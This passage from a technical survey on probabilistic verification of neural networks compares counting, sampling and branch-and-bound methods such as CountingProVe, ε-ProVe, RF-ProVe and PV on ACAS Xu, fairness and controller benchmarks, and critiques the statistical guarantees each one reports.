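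Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) made exact counting faster with ProVe_SLR, a program described in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*. It computes linear bounds instead of calling a complete verifier, and checks many boxes at once on a graphics processor. It took 4.6 to 12.4 hours on three ACAS Xu networks and less than six hours on a robot controller with 13 inputs, so the number of inputs alone does not determine the time.

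They estimate that splitting each of five inputs in two, twelve times over, would produce 5 × 2¹² boxes, which would take 28 hours to check at five seconds per box. But if every combination of intervals occurred, there would be (2¹²)⁵ = 2⁶⁰ boxes, which would take more than a hundred billion years. Exact counting is possible only because most large boxes are entirely good or entirely bad and need no further splitting.

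Proving (I, O, p) doesn't require an exact count. In the one-neuron example, the first round on the upper right quarter leaves 81.25% of the square proved good and 6.25% proved bad, which is enough to prove p = 0.8 and refute p = 0.95. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) use such running bounds, which hold with certainty and tighten with every cut. They report that their program compares favourably with ProVe_SLR. They also prove that it eventually decides every property except in borderline cases, such as p = 0.875 here, where the proved share keeps getting closer to the target but never reaches it.

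### CountingProVe: following one random path

Since exact counting was out of reach for ACAS Xu in their first paper, Marzari and colleagues also proposed a randomised method, CountingProVe. Instead of examining every part of the region, it follows one path down to a part small enough to count exactly:

1. Try to count the violations in the current box exactly, and give up after a fraction of a second.
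2. If that fails, find many violating inputs by random sampling and compute their median along one input.
3. Cut the box at the median, so that each side has about half of the violations.
4. Choose one side by the toss of a coin, discard the other and return to step 1.
5. When an exact count succeeds after s cuts, multiply the number of violations by 2ˢ.

If every cut divided the violations evenly, the result would be exactly right. If a cut puts 90% of them on the left, doubling gives 180% of the true number when the coin toss comes up left and 20% when it comes up right, which average to 100%. The estimate is therefore correct on average however unevenly the program cuts. A poor sample in step 2 makes the result less precise but does not invalidate the guarantee.

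Marzari and colleagues use Markov's inequality to get a guarantee from an average. Under this inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with a probability of at most 1/c. They divide each estimate by 2^β, so the result exceeds the true rate with a probability of at most 2^−β. With their choice of β = 0.02, this limit is 98.6%, so a single run gives almost no guarantee. But the program makes 350 independent runs and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if all 350 are. The probability of that is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%, so the smallest result is a lower bound on the violation rate with at least 99.2% confidence.

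For an upper bound, the program counts good inputs in the same way and subtracts the result from 100%. This bound also has 99.2% confidence. The interval between the two bounds is wrong if either bound is wrong, so its guaranteed confidence is 98.4%, not the 99.2% that the paper assigns to it. Using 383 runs for each bound instead of 350 would raise the guaranteed confidence to 99%.

The division by 2^β also limits how tight the upper bound can be. When a network has no violations, a perfectly balanced run still gives a good share of only 98.6%, which leaves an upper bound of 1.4% on violations. Taking the smallest good share from 350 runs loosens the bound further. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* lists five ACAS Xu networks that have no violations of another property, and their upper bounds range from 2.26% to 2.88%. With these settings, CountingProVe can hardly ever support a claim of p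 = 0.99, even for a network with no violations.

A smaller β would narrow the interval but require more runs, because β times the number of runs has to stay near 7. On a network with a violation rate of 55.2%, five runs with β = 1.5 took 32 seconds and gave an interval from 19% to 84%. The lower end is almost exactly 55.2% divided by 2^1.5, so the cuts were well balanced and the division caused nearly all of the gap between the lower end and the actual rate. With β = 0.02 and 350 runs, the interval narrowed to between 54.1% and 57.5%, but the time rose to 34 minutes.

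### Violation rates for ACAS Xu

Marzari and colleagues applied CountingProVe to property 2 on 34 networks. The intervals averaged 2.83 percentage points wide and took 242 minutes each to compute. The table shows six of the networks, along with the later exact results and estimates from one million random inputs, which come from another paper by the same group.

| Network | CountingProVe interval | Time (min) | Exact violation rate | Time | Estimate from a million inputs |
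|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 | – | – | 0.75% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 | – | – | 2.65% |
| 3.3 | 0% to 2.54% | 245 | 0% | 74 s | 0% |
| 4.3 | 1.30% to 3.61% | 243 | 1.43% | 526 min | 1.44% |
| 4.9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 247 | 0.15% | 741 min | 0.15% |
| 5.8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 241 | 2.2% | 275 min | 2.26% |

For network 2.7, the interval refutes p = 0.98 and supports p = 0.94. A yes/no verifier finds a counterexample for this network in about eight seconds but can't establish either result. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the difference by converting the lower bound of 2.35% into at least 23,547 violating points when inputs are rounded to three decimals. That number matches a grid of 1,001 × 1,001 points, which covers only two input variables. With five variables and 1,001 values for each, the count would be more than 23 trillion.

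The paper describes all 34 networks as violating the property, but its appendix reports that α,β-CROWN proved network 3.3 free of violations in 74 seconds. The interval is still correct, since it includes 0%. The yes/no verifier gives a stronger answer here in much less time, so it makes sense to run it first and count only if it finds a counterexample.

A bigger problem for CountingProVe is that plain random sampling gives a narrower interval, as the last column of the table shows. Testing one million random inputs took about half a second and, by Hoeffding's inequality, determines the violation rate to within 0.16 percentage points at 99% confidence. This interval is about nine times narrower than CountingProVe's. For all 33 networks with both results, the sampled estimate lies inside the CountingProVe interval. Both methods give a number with a confidence level, and neither shows where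 the violations are. CountingProVe uses three million random points to compute a single median on these networks, three times as many as plain sampling uses in total.

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli argue that sampling can miss rare violations. They tested a small network with three inputs, for which a million samples found no violations, while ProVe_SLR found a rate of 0.00012%. At that rate, a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average and miss them all about 30% of the time. The result is also consistent with the sampling guarantee, because a million samples without a violation only imply, at 99% confidence, that the rate is below 0.00046%, which it is. The example is a good reason not to report "0%" after a sample without violations, and to use an exact method or multilevel splitting if such rates matter. It gives little reason to use CountingProVe, whose upper bound can't get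 close to such a small rate with the settings above.

Using ProVe_SLR for the exact counts inside CountingProVe reduced the time to compute a lower bound from more than two hours to 45–59 minutes on the three networks tested, but sampling is still thousands of times faster.

"Property 2" can mean different conditions in different papers. Li and colleagues, who compute guaranteed ranges for probabilities, call an output unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. In the usual version, an output is unsafe when that score is the highest, so their bounds can't be compared with these violation rates.

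### ε-ProVe: boxes that are almost entirely good

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents ε-ProVe, a program that finds where the good inputs are. It keeps the splitting but replaces the verifier with random sampling. The program runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all of them are good, it returns the box as safe. If all are bad, it marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and tests the parts, down to a minimum size. It leaves out any box of that size that is still mixed.

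The guarantee comes from a theorem about tolerance limits that Wilks proved in 1942. If n values are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of all further values will be no smaller than the smallest of those n. Here, each value is the margin by which an output satisfies the property, so if the smallest sampled margin is zero or more, at least a share R of the box satisfies the property with that probability. This is the same calculation as in the 66-run test, applied to one box at a time.

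With R = 0.995, a box in which more than 0.5% of the volume is bad has a probability of at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ of passing 3,500 tests. These small chances add up over many boxes. The paper's guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of every returned box is bad. The boxes don't overlap, so at most 0.5% of their total volume is bad.

The sample size calculation uses the number of boxes the program returns, but it should use the number it tests, because each mixed box tested is another chance for an unlucky sample to pass. The 3,500 samples are enough for about 41,000 tests. The program allowed up to 18 successive cuts, which could in principle lead to more than 500,000 tests, and 4,006 samples would be enough for that many.

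These are the results for property 2 on the same six networks:

| Network | Boxes returned | Share of the region in the boxes | Share supported at 99.9% confidence | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 96.9% | 26.9 |
| 2.7 | 2,165 | 95.69% | 95.2% | 23.6 |
| 3.3 | 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.4 |
| 4.3 | 2,395 | 97.38% | 96.8% | 18.9 |
| 4.9 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.1% | 4.3 |
| 5.8 | 2,357 | 95.15% | 94.6% | 27.5 |

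The fourth column is the third multiplied by 0.995, because up to 0.5% of the boxes' volume may be bad. The paper reports the third column as the "safe rate" and takes the result for network 3.3 to mean that the whole region is safe, but the samples only support the claim that at least 99.5% of it is. VeriNet, a yes/no verifier, was needed to confirm that all of it is safe.

The paper reports that, over all its experiments, the boxes cover 1.27% less than the share found by exact counting or sampling. For two robot controllers with 22 inputs, they cover 4% to 5% less. As with PREMAP, the choice of cut matters. On network 2.1, selecting the input at random and cutting at the median produced 22,853 boxes in more than four minutes, while a rule designed to separate good samples from bad ones produced 2,462 in 27 seconds.

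The paper also proves a lower bound on how much of the good volume the boxes cover, but it gives no guarantee for ACAS Xu, so the evidence for good coverage there is experimental. With the region scaled to the unit cube, the bound requires the smallest box, with sides of length ε, to have a volume εᵈ greater than 1 − R. For d = 5 inputs and R = 0.995, ε must be above 0.34. The bound also assumes that the good inputs form boxes with sides at least 3ε long, which wouldn't fit in the cube.

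A separate experiment tested the 0.5% limit by running an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had returned for a network with two inputs. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* reports that only two of the boxes contained any violations, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. The paper gives the expected maximum as 0.05%, but it should be 0.5%, so both rates were less than a tenth of what the guarantee allows.

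### Learning fewer boxes with decision trees

Thousands of boxes are hard to inspect and slow to search. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, try to cover the preimage with fewer. Their program, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs, labels each as good or bad, and trains decision trees on these examples. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the speed is below 1.3, chosen to separate good examples from bad ones. Each path through the tree describes a box. The program limits each path to five tests and trains many different trees, so that one tree can find regions that another misses.

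A box that contains only good examples is a candidate. Since it may contain very few examples, the program normally draws 1,379 new inputs from the box and discards the box if any of them is bad. The program continues until the boxes cover a chosen share of the preimage, as estimated from samples.

The method has two error parameters: ε, the largest share of the returned volume that may be bad, and δ, the probability that the guarantee fails. The experiments use ε = 0.5% and δ = 0.1%, for which the formula behind the 66-run test gives the 1,379 samples.

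That formula is right for one box that someone chose before drawing the sample. RF-ProVe departs from this in three ways:

- It tests many boxes, each with its own 0.1% chance of error. For 136 boxes, the guaranteed confidence falls from 99.9% to about 86%, and lower still if we count the rejected candidates.
- It accepts a box without new samples if the box already contains enough good training examples. But the tree drew the box around those examples because they were good, so they aren't an independent test.
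- The boxes may overlap. If several boxes share a large good part and each has its own bad strip, the bad share of the union can be larger than that of any single box.

The first two problems are easy to fix. Twice as many new samples per box would be enough for about a thousand tests, and the program could always draw new samples. Fixing the third requires boxes that don't overlap, or a separate random test of the whole union.

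There are no results for ACAS Xu. The experiments use VCAS and the three reinforcement-learning controllers on which Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP, with a target coverage of 90% for VCAS and rejoin and 75% for the other two:

| Controller | Method | Regions | Coverage | Bad share | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
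| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2.0 |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59.0 |
| Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656.5 |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260.2 |
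| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66.0 |

RF-ProVe's largest gain was on the rejoin controller, where it reached 90% coverage in about a minute with 136 boxes. PREMAP stopped at 78.7% after eleven minutes, and ε-ProVe ran out of memory at 85%. ε-ProVe was faster on the cart-pole and the lander, although the paper claims that RF-ProVe takes less time throughout. The paper also describes all the methods as using boxes, but PREMAP uses polytopes with slanted faces. RF-ProVe often needs fewer regions despite using a simpler shape, probably because it tolerates some errors. It can accept a box that slightly crosses the boundary, while PREMAP must exclude every input that its linear bounds can't prove good.

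The new samples keep the errors low on the harder problems. Without them, the bad share was 3.5% for the lander and 3.4% for the rejoin controller. It was only 0.39% for the cart-pole, so the training examples alone were almost enough there.

RF-ProVe also has a coverage theorem, but these experiments don't meet its conditions. With eight inputs and trees of depth five, the theorem would require more than 10¹⁵training examples, and the experiments used 20,000. As with ε-ProVe, the reported coverage is an estimate from samples.

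### The guarantees on one scale

We can compare most of these methods by the largest share p that each supports for the same network. For network 4.3 and property 2, rounded down to one decimal, the figures are:

| Method | Supported share p | Confidence | Time | What it shows about single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count (ProVe_SLR) | 98.5% | certain | 526 min | every input in a good box is good |
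| A million random inputs | 98.3% | 99.9% | 0.5 s | nothing beyond the samples |
| ε-ProVe | 96.8% | 99.9% | 19 s | at least 99.5% of each box is good |
| CountingProVe | 96.3% | 99.2% | 243 min | nothing |

The times come from different computers, but the gaps between the times are too large for this to matter much. "Certain" here means certain if the software and arithmetic are correct, leaving aside anything the program leaves undecided at its finest resolution. PREMAP with an exact volume belongs in the first row. RF-ProVe is designed to give the same kind of guarantee as ε-ProVe.

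If the only question is whether the share reaches p, plain sampling gives a better answer than either probabilistic method and takes less time. ε-ProVe is worth the extra seconds if someone wants to use the boxes, for example to retrain the network outside them. Relying on the network in flight whenever the aircraft's state lies in a box requires more caution. The 0.5% refers to volume, and the aircraft could spend much of its time in that part. The 99.9% confidence doesn't help, because it concerns the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not the states the aircraft will encounter.

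The boxes can still lead to a proof. A yes/no verifier could check each box separately, and every box that passed would contain only good inputs. In the experiment with 252 boxes, the exact counter found no violations in 250 of them. A box's volume is the product of its side lengths, so the volumes can be added up without the exact volume methods that polytopes need.

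## Fairness and noise benchmarks: replacing volume by probability

A share of volume equals the probability of an allowed output only if every input in the region is equally likely, which is rarely true for a working controller.

In the one-neuron example, g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives an allowed output on 87.5% of the unit square. All the bad inputs lie in the quarter where x₁ and x₂ both exceed 0.5, and they fill half of it. If a controller's inputs fall mostly in that quarter and are spread evenly there, it fails about half the time.

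If no part of the region is more than M times as likely as under a uniform distribution, the probability of a bad output is at most M times the bad share of the volume. For a controller that never leaves the quarter, M is 4, so the bound is 4 × 12.5% = 50%. The proof for the aircraft network VCAS left 9.2% of the region uncertified. If no encounter is more than twice as likely as under a uniform distribution, the network could give the wrong advisory in up to 18.4% of encounters.

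The more general property is

P(f(x) ∈ O) ≥ p

where x follows a stated probability distribution over the inputs. With a uniform distribution over I, this is the quantitative property (I, O, p). The general version also covers inputs that have no volume. The intruder's fixed climb rate in VCAS gets probability 1 at a single value, and the lunar lander's leg indicators get probabilities for 0 and 1 and none for the values in between.

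### Weighing boxes

Probabilities of disjoint regions add up just as volumes do, so we can still divide the inputs into pieces and total the good ones. The new difficulty is to find the probability of each piece. For a box this is easy if the inputs are independent. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that input i is at most t. The probability of the box with sides [aᵢ, bᵢ] is then

(F₁(b₁) − F₁(a₁)) × … × (F_d(b_d) − F_d(a_d))

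Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and that each has F(t) = t², which makes high values more likely. We cut the square into boxes as before:

| Part of the square | Area | Probability | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 0.500 | 0.250 | good |
| Lower right quarter | 0.250 | 0.188 | good |
| Upper right quarter: lower left part | 0.063 | 0.098 | good |
| Upper right quarter: upper right part | 0.063 | 0.191 | bad, except at one corner point |
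| Upper right quarter: other two parts | 0.125 | 0.273 | mixed |

The good boxes have a total area of 0.8125 but a total probability of 0.535. Subtracting the bad box's area and probability from 1 gives upper bounds of 0.9375 and 0.809. The true values are 0.875 and 0.656, so a requirement of p = 0.85 holds for volume but not for probability. These boxes are enough to refute the probability version, because the upper bound of 0.809 on the probability is below 0.85.

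Whether a box is good depends only on the network. If the distribution changes, for example because an aircraft starts flying different routes, we can keep the boxes and recalculate their weights without analysing the network again.

The probability of a polytope with slanted faces is harder to compute. The exact volume methods weight every point equally, and most distributions have no simple formula for the probability of a general polytope. We can get a lower bound by multiplying the polytope's volume by the lowest probability density in it. In the upper right quarter, the polytope x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 has an area of 0.125, and the density 4x₁x₂ is at least 1 there, so its probability is at least 0.125. Adding the probability of the other three quarters of the square gives a lower bound of 0.5625, which is higher than the bound from the boxes.

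### Probabilistic branch and bound

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use boxes for this reason. Their program, PV, keeps a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the probability of an allowed output. It starts with ℓ = 0, u = 1 and one box that contains all inputs, then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the undecided boxes with the highest probability, as many as the computer can process at once.
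2. Compute linear bounds on the network's output over each of them.
3. If a box is entirely good, add its probability to ℓ. If it is entirely bad, subtract its probability from u.
4. Cut each remaining box in two.

The true probability always lies between ℓ and u, so a user can stop the program at any time. To decide whether the probability meets a requirement of p = 0.9, the program runs until ℓ reaches 0.9 or u falls below 0.9.

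PV can handle inputs with unbounded ranges. It cuts such an input first at 0, then at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the remaining tail is so improbable that PV no longer selects it. For a categorical input such as occupation, PV separates one category from the rest. To choose which input to cut, it tries cutting each one, using quick interval arithmetic, and takes the cut that brings one of the two resulting parts closest to a decision.

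Inputs are often dependent, as age and income are. PV accepts Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from conditional probabilities, such as the probability of each income bracket given a person's age. If the inputs are correlated and normally distributed, PV writes them as z = Ax + μ, where the entries of x are independent, and adds this formula to the network as an extra first layer. The boxes then lie in the space of x, where their probabilities are easy to compute because the entries are independent.

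Some requirements combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, compares how often a network says yes to two groups:

P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ

A common choice for γ is 0.8. Boetius and colleagues rewrite the ratio as p₁p₄/(p₂p₃), where

- p₁ is the probability that a person is disadvantaged and gets a yes,
- p₂ is the probability that a person is disadvantaged,
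- p₃ is the probability that a person is advantaged and gets a yes,
- p₄ is the probability that a person is advantaged.

PV bounds all four probabilities at the same time and combines the bounds by interval arithmetic. Suppose each group makes up half the population, and after a few rounds p₁ is between 0.15 and 0.25 and p₃ is between 0.18 and 0.25. The ratio is then between 0.6 and 1.39, a range too wide to show whether the network passes. If further cuts narrow p₁ to between 0.18 and 0.20 and p₃ to between 0.20 and 0.22, the ratio is at least 0.18/0.22 ≈ 0.82, and the network passes.

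### When the search is certain to finish

PV is sound if the bounds on the network are valid, because it then never misclassifies a box. Boetius and colleagues don't account for rounding errors in the sums of probabilities, though they note that the method could be extended to do so.

Completeness takes more. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV eventually answers every question if the following conditions hold:

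- The bounds on the output converge to its true value as a box shrinks.
- The program eventually selects every undecided box that has a positive probability.
- The program eventually cuts along every input that still has a range.
- The combined probabilities don't lie exactly on the threshold.
- The probability that the output lies exactly on the boundary of the allowed set is zero.

Their linear bounds and their way of selecting boxes meet the conditions that apply to them. The rule for choosing cuts used in their experiments doesn't, because it could go on forever without cutting along one of the inputs. They describe a version of the rule that periodically cuts a box's longest side, which restores the guarantee and performs about as well.

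The paper's own formula for demographic parity breaks the last condition. It uses an input x_a that is 1 for advantaged people and 0 for everyone else, and expresses "disadvantaged" as −x_a ≥ 0. For every disadvantaged person, −x_a is exactly 0, so the boundary has a large probability. For such cases, the paper suggests replacing "≥ 0" with "≥ ε" for some small positive ε, but then nobody would count as disadvantaged. Writing the condition as 0.5 − x_a ≥ 0 solves the problem. The program isn't affected, because it sets x_a to exactly 0 or 1 when it cuts along that input.

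### Results on fairness

The first benchmark comes from FairSquare, a fairness verifier from 2017. It consists of three networks with two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons each, two definitions of fairness and three input distributions. With a limit of 15 minutes, PV solved four more problems than FairSquare. On the problems that both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and a maximum of 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and a maximum of 657.

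Boetius and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from US census data. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the property to verify is demographic parity between the sexes. The smallest version has only the person's sex as an input, and the largest adds seven more, including age, education and weekly working hours. On networks with ten hidden neurons, PV took less than 30 minutes for up to seven inputs and exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

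All of these inputs take a finite number of values, so we can also run the network on every combination and add up the probabilities. There are 38,000 combinations with four inputs and 2.4 billion with eight. Boetius and colleagues found that this enumeration was faster than PV with up to three inputs and slower with four or more. But a network with ten hidden neurons needs only a few hundred arithmetic operations per combination, so a carefully written program could probably check all 2.4 billion in minutes. PV should be more likely to stay faster when inputs are continuous or networks are large.

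Network size hardly affected PV's running time on the version with four inputs, even for networks with one layer of 10,000 neurons or ten layers of ten neurons each. Boetius and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the larger networks didn't predict incomes any better and may have learned equally simple boundaries between yes and no.

A proof of fairness also depends on the input distribution, which for MiniACSIncome is a Bayesian network fitted to the census data. If this distribution misrepresents, for example, how education and working hours vary together among women, the proof still holds for the fitted distribution but may not hold for the population.

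### Results on ACAS Xu

Boetius and colleagues also tested their bounds on the aircraft networks from the previous section, with uniform inputs and property 2. The table gives the range that they proved for the violation rate after three different times, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
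| 4.3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4.9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5.8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

For network 4.3, ten seconds are enough to prove p = 0.97. On the same computer, ε-ProVe took 65 seconds and supported only about 96.4%, with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty. ε-ProVe did better on network 4.9, with an upper bound of 0.73% on violations after 20 seconds. In 13 of 36 cases, the bounds that hold with certainty were both tighter and faster to compute.

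The range shrinks slowly once it is narrow. For network 4.3, sixty times as much computation reduced it only from 1.65 to 0.63 percentage points, so checking a requirement close to the true rate could still take many hours.

Another experiment models small errors in an aircraft's measurements. Boetius and colleagues took 25 random encounters and let the distance to the intruder and its direction vary by up to 5% of their full ranges. They bounded the probability of each of the five advisories for every encounter, giving 125 problems. The average time was 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes reported for SpaceScanner, an earlier program. The encounters differed because the data behind the earlier experiment isn't public, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than 90-fold difference in time.

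### Gaussian noise

Measurement noise usually follows a bell curve, not a uniform distribution. Li and colleagues, whose method for guaranteed ranges uses samples to place its cuts, tested it on ACAS Xu with normally distributed inputs. They compared it with ProbStar, which follows the pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. These are the proven ranges for the probability of a safe output, under their version of property 2:

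| Network | Li and colleagues | Time (s) | ProbStar | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 98.5% to 100% | 47 | 93.4% to 99.7% | 316 |
| 2.2 | 92.4% to 99.2% | 241 | 89.3% to 98.0% | 430 |
| 2.9 | 95.4% to 99.99% | 249 | 88.0% to 99.97% | 747 |
| 5.3 | 97.3% to 100% | 81 | 95.4% to 100% | 145 |

Li and colleagues' ranges are narrower and took less time to compute, although their program ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar can't use one. Most of the improvement is in the lower bound, which is the bound used to prove p = 0.9. ProbStar's upper bounds are often tighter. Both ranges are valid, so for network 2.2 we can combine them and conclude that the probability is between 92.4% and 98.0%.

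Li and colleagues also report that basic branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the ACAS Xu networks they tested. They attribute this method to Boetius and colleagues, but their version always cuts the longest side of a box, while Boetius and colleagues used a better rule in their experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence against PV.

With more inputs, the ranges can become too wide to be useful. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues' ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide, depending on the network and the property. ProbStar's were 36 to 83 points.

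Boetius and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons, as the best yes/no verifiers do, but note that the resulting pieces are no longer boxes and that computing their probabilities takes a lot of computation. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses this approach.

### Distributions known only within bounds

All these methods need an exact distribution, but engineers rarely have one. They may know roughly how often each input is high without knowing how often two inputs are high together.

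In the example with F(t) = t², each input exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.75. If the inputs are independent, both exceed 0.5 with probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56. If we don't know how they depend on each other, this probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. The other three quarters of the square, where every output is good, then have a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. If we also don't know the exact probability that each input exceeds 0.5, only that it is between 0.7 and 0.8, the guaranteed probability of a good output falls from 0.25 to 0.2.

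In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) propose a way to carry such incomplete knowledge through a network. An interval belief structure describes one input by a list of intervals, each with a lowest and a highest probability, such as "between 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.7 to 0.8". A copula describes how the inputs depend on each other. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the copula C(u, v) is the probability that x₁ falls in the lowest fraction u of its distribution and x₂ in the lowest fraction v of its own. If the inputs are independent, C(u, v) = uv. An imprecise copula gives only lower and upper bounds on C.

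These limits bound the probability of any box. Since each input is at most 0.5 with probability 0.25, the probability that both exceed 0.5 is

C(1, 1) − C(0.25, 1) − C(1, 0.25) + C(0.25, 0.25) = 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 + C(0.25, 0.25)

If the dependence is unknown, C(0.25, 0.25) can be anything from 0 to 0.25, which gives the range from 0.5 to 0.75 above. In general, the lower bound uses the lower limit of C in terms with a plus sign and the upper limit in terms with a minus sign.

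The method works through the network layer by layer. For each combination of input intervals, it bounds the combination's probability and calculates the interval of the weighted sum that enters each neuron. It then applies ReLU to the intervals and bounds how the neurons' outputs depend on each other. ReLU turns all negative values into zero, which makes the copula ill-defined there, so the method merges all intervals that reach zero or below.

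This merging can lose a lot of information. In the one-neuron example, if we describe each input by two intervals, [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], the intervals for x₁ + x₂ − 1 are [−1, 0], [−0.5, 0.5] and [0, 1]. All three contain zero, so they merge into one, and the method can't prove that any output is good. With four intervals per input, and with independent inputs and F(t) = t², the method gives the same range as the boxes, from 0.535 to 0.809 (again ignoring a boundary point).

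The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. If each of the parking network's two inputs has four intervals, each of its 20 hidden neurons could have 16, and the next layer could require 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave implementing the method to future work and expect to need better rules for merging intervals. No implementation seems to have appeared since.

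### From one decision to a whole run

Even with the right distribution, P(f(x) ∈ O) ≥ 0.9 covers only one decision, and a controller makes many in a row. If 50 decisions were independent and each were allowed with probability 0.9, all 50 would be allowed with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

The states in a run aren't independent, because each action affects the next state. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) expresses the probability of a run as the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each transition, given the previous state and the controller's action.

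Depending on the transitions, the chance that all 50 decisions are right can be anything from 0 to 0.9. Suppose a vehicle drives on a circular track with ten equal sections, and its controller makes a wrong decision in one of them. If the vehicle is equally likely to start in any section and stays there, 90% of runs contain no mistake. If it moves on by one section at each step, every run contains a mistake within ten steps. In both cases, 90% of the decisions across all runs are right.

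For a guarantee that holds however the decisions depend on each other, we have to add up their chances of failure. If each of n decisions is right with probability at least p, all of them are right with probability at least 1 − n(1 − p). With n = 50 and p = 0.9, this bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a 90% chance that all 50 decisions are right, we would need p = 0.998 at every step. That probability must be computed over the distribution of states at that step, which depends on all the earlier decisions.

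A wrong decision also doesn't always lead to failure. A cart-pole controller can push the wrong way once and recover at the next step. Testing whole runs in a simulator, as *CORE-RL* does, accounts for such recoveries.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a proof instead. Their method, MOSAIC, groups the continuous states into a finite number of regions and finds which regions the controller can reach from each one, and with what probabilities, when hardware faults or noise disturb it. The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which some transitions are random and others are undetermined. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the lowest and highest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps.

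An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose that a vehicle is either far from an obstacle, near it or in a collision. From any far state, it stays far with probability 0.99 and comes near with probability 0.01. From a near state, it returns to a far state with probability 0.99 if it brakes and 0.5 if it doesn't, and otherwise it collides. The bounds on the network don't establish whether the vehicle always brakes when near.

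Let a_k and b_k be the probabilities of avoiding a collision for k more steps from a far and a near state. Both are 1 for k = 0. After that,

a_{k+1} = 0.99a_k + 0.01b_k

and b_{k+1} is 0.5a_k in the worst case and 0.99a_k in the best. After 50 steps, a₅₀ is 0.783 in the worst case and 0.995 in the best, so a vehicle that starts far away avoids a collision with a probability of at least 78.3% and at most 99.5%. To narrow the range, the program can divide the near region into states where the network provably brakes and states where it may not.

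Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on controllers for several standard control problems. MOSAIC produces bounds for different starting states and identifies regions from which it can guarantee safe behaviour. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to controllers that choose their actions at random, with transition probabilities known only within intervals.

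The polytopes from the earlier sections could help here, because they show in which states the network chooses a given action. Their total volume is less useful. Even if we have proved that the network brakes in 90% of the near region, the guarantee over 50 steps is only 78.3%, since the vehicle might always enter the region in the other 10%. But if noise spreads the vehicle's arrivals evenly over the near region, whatever happened before, the network brakes with probability at least 0.9 each time. Then b_{k+1} is at least (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5)a_k = 0.941a_k, and the guarantee rises to 97.2%.
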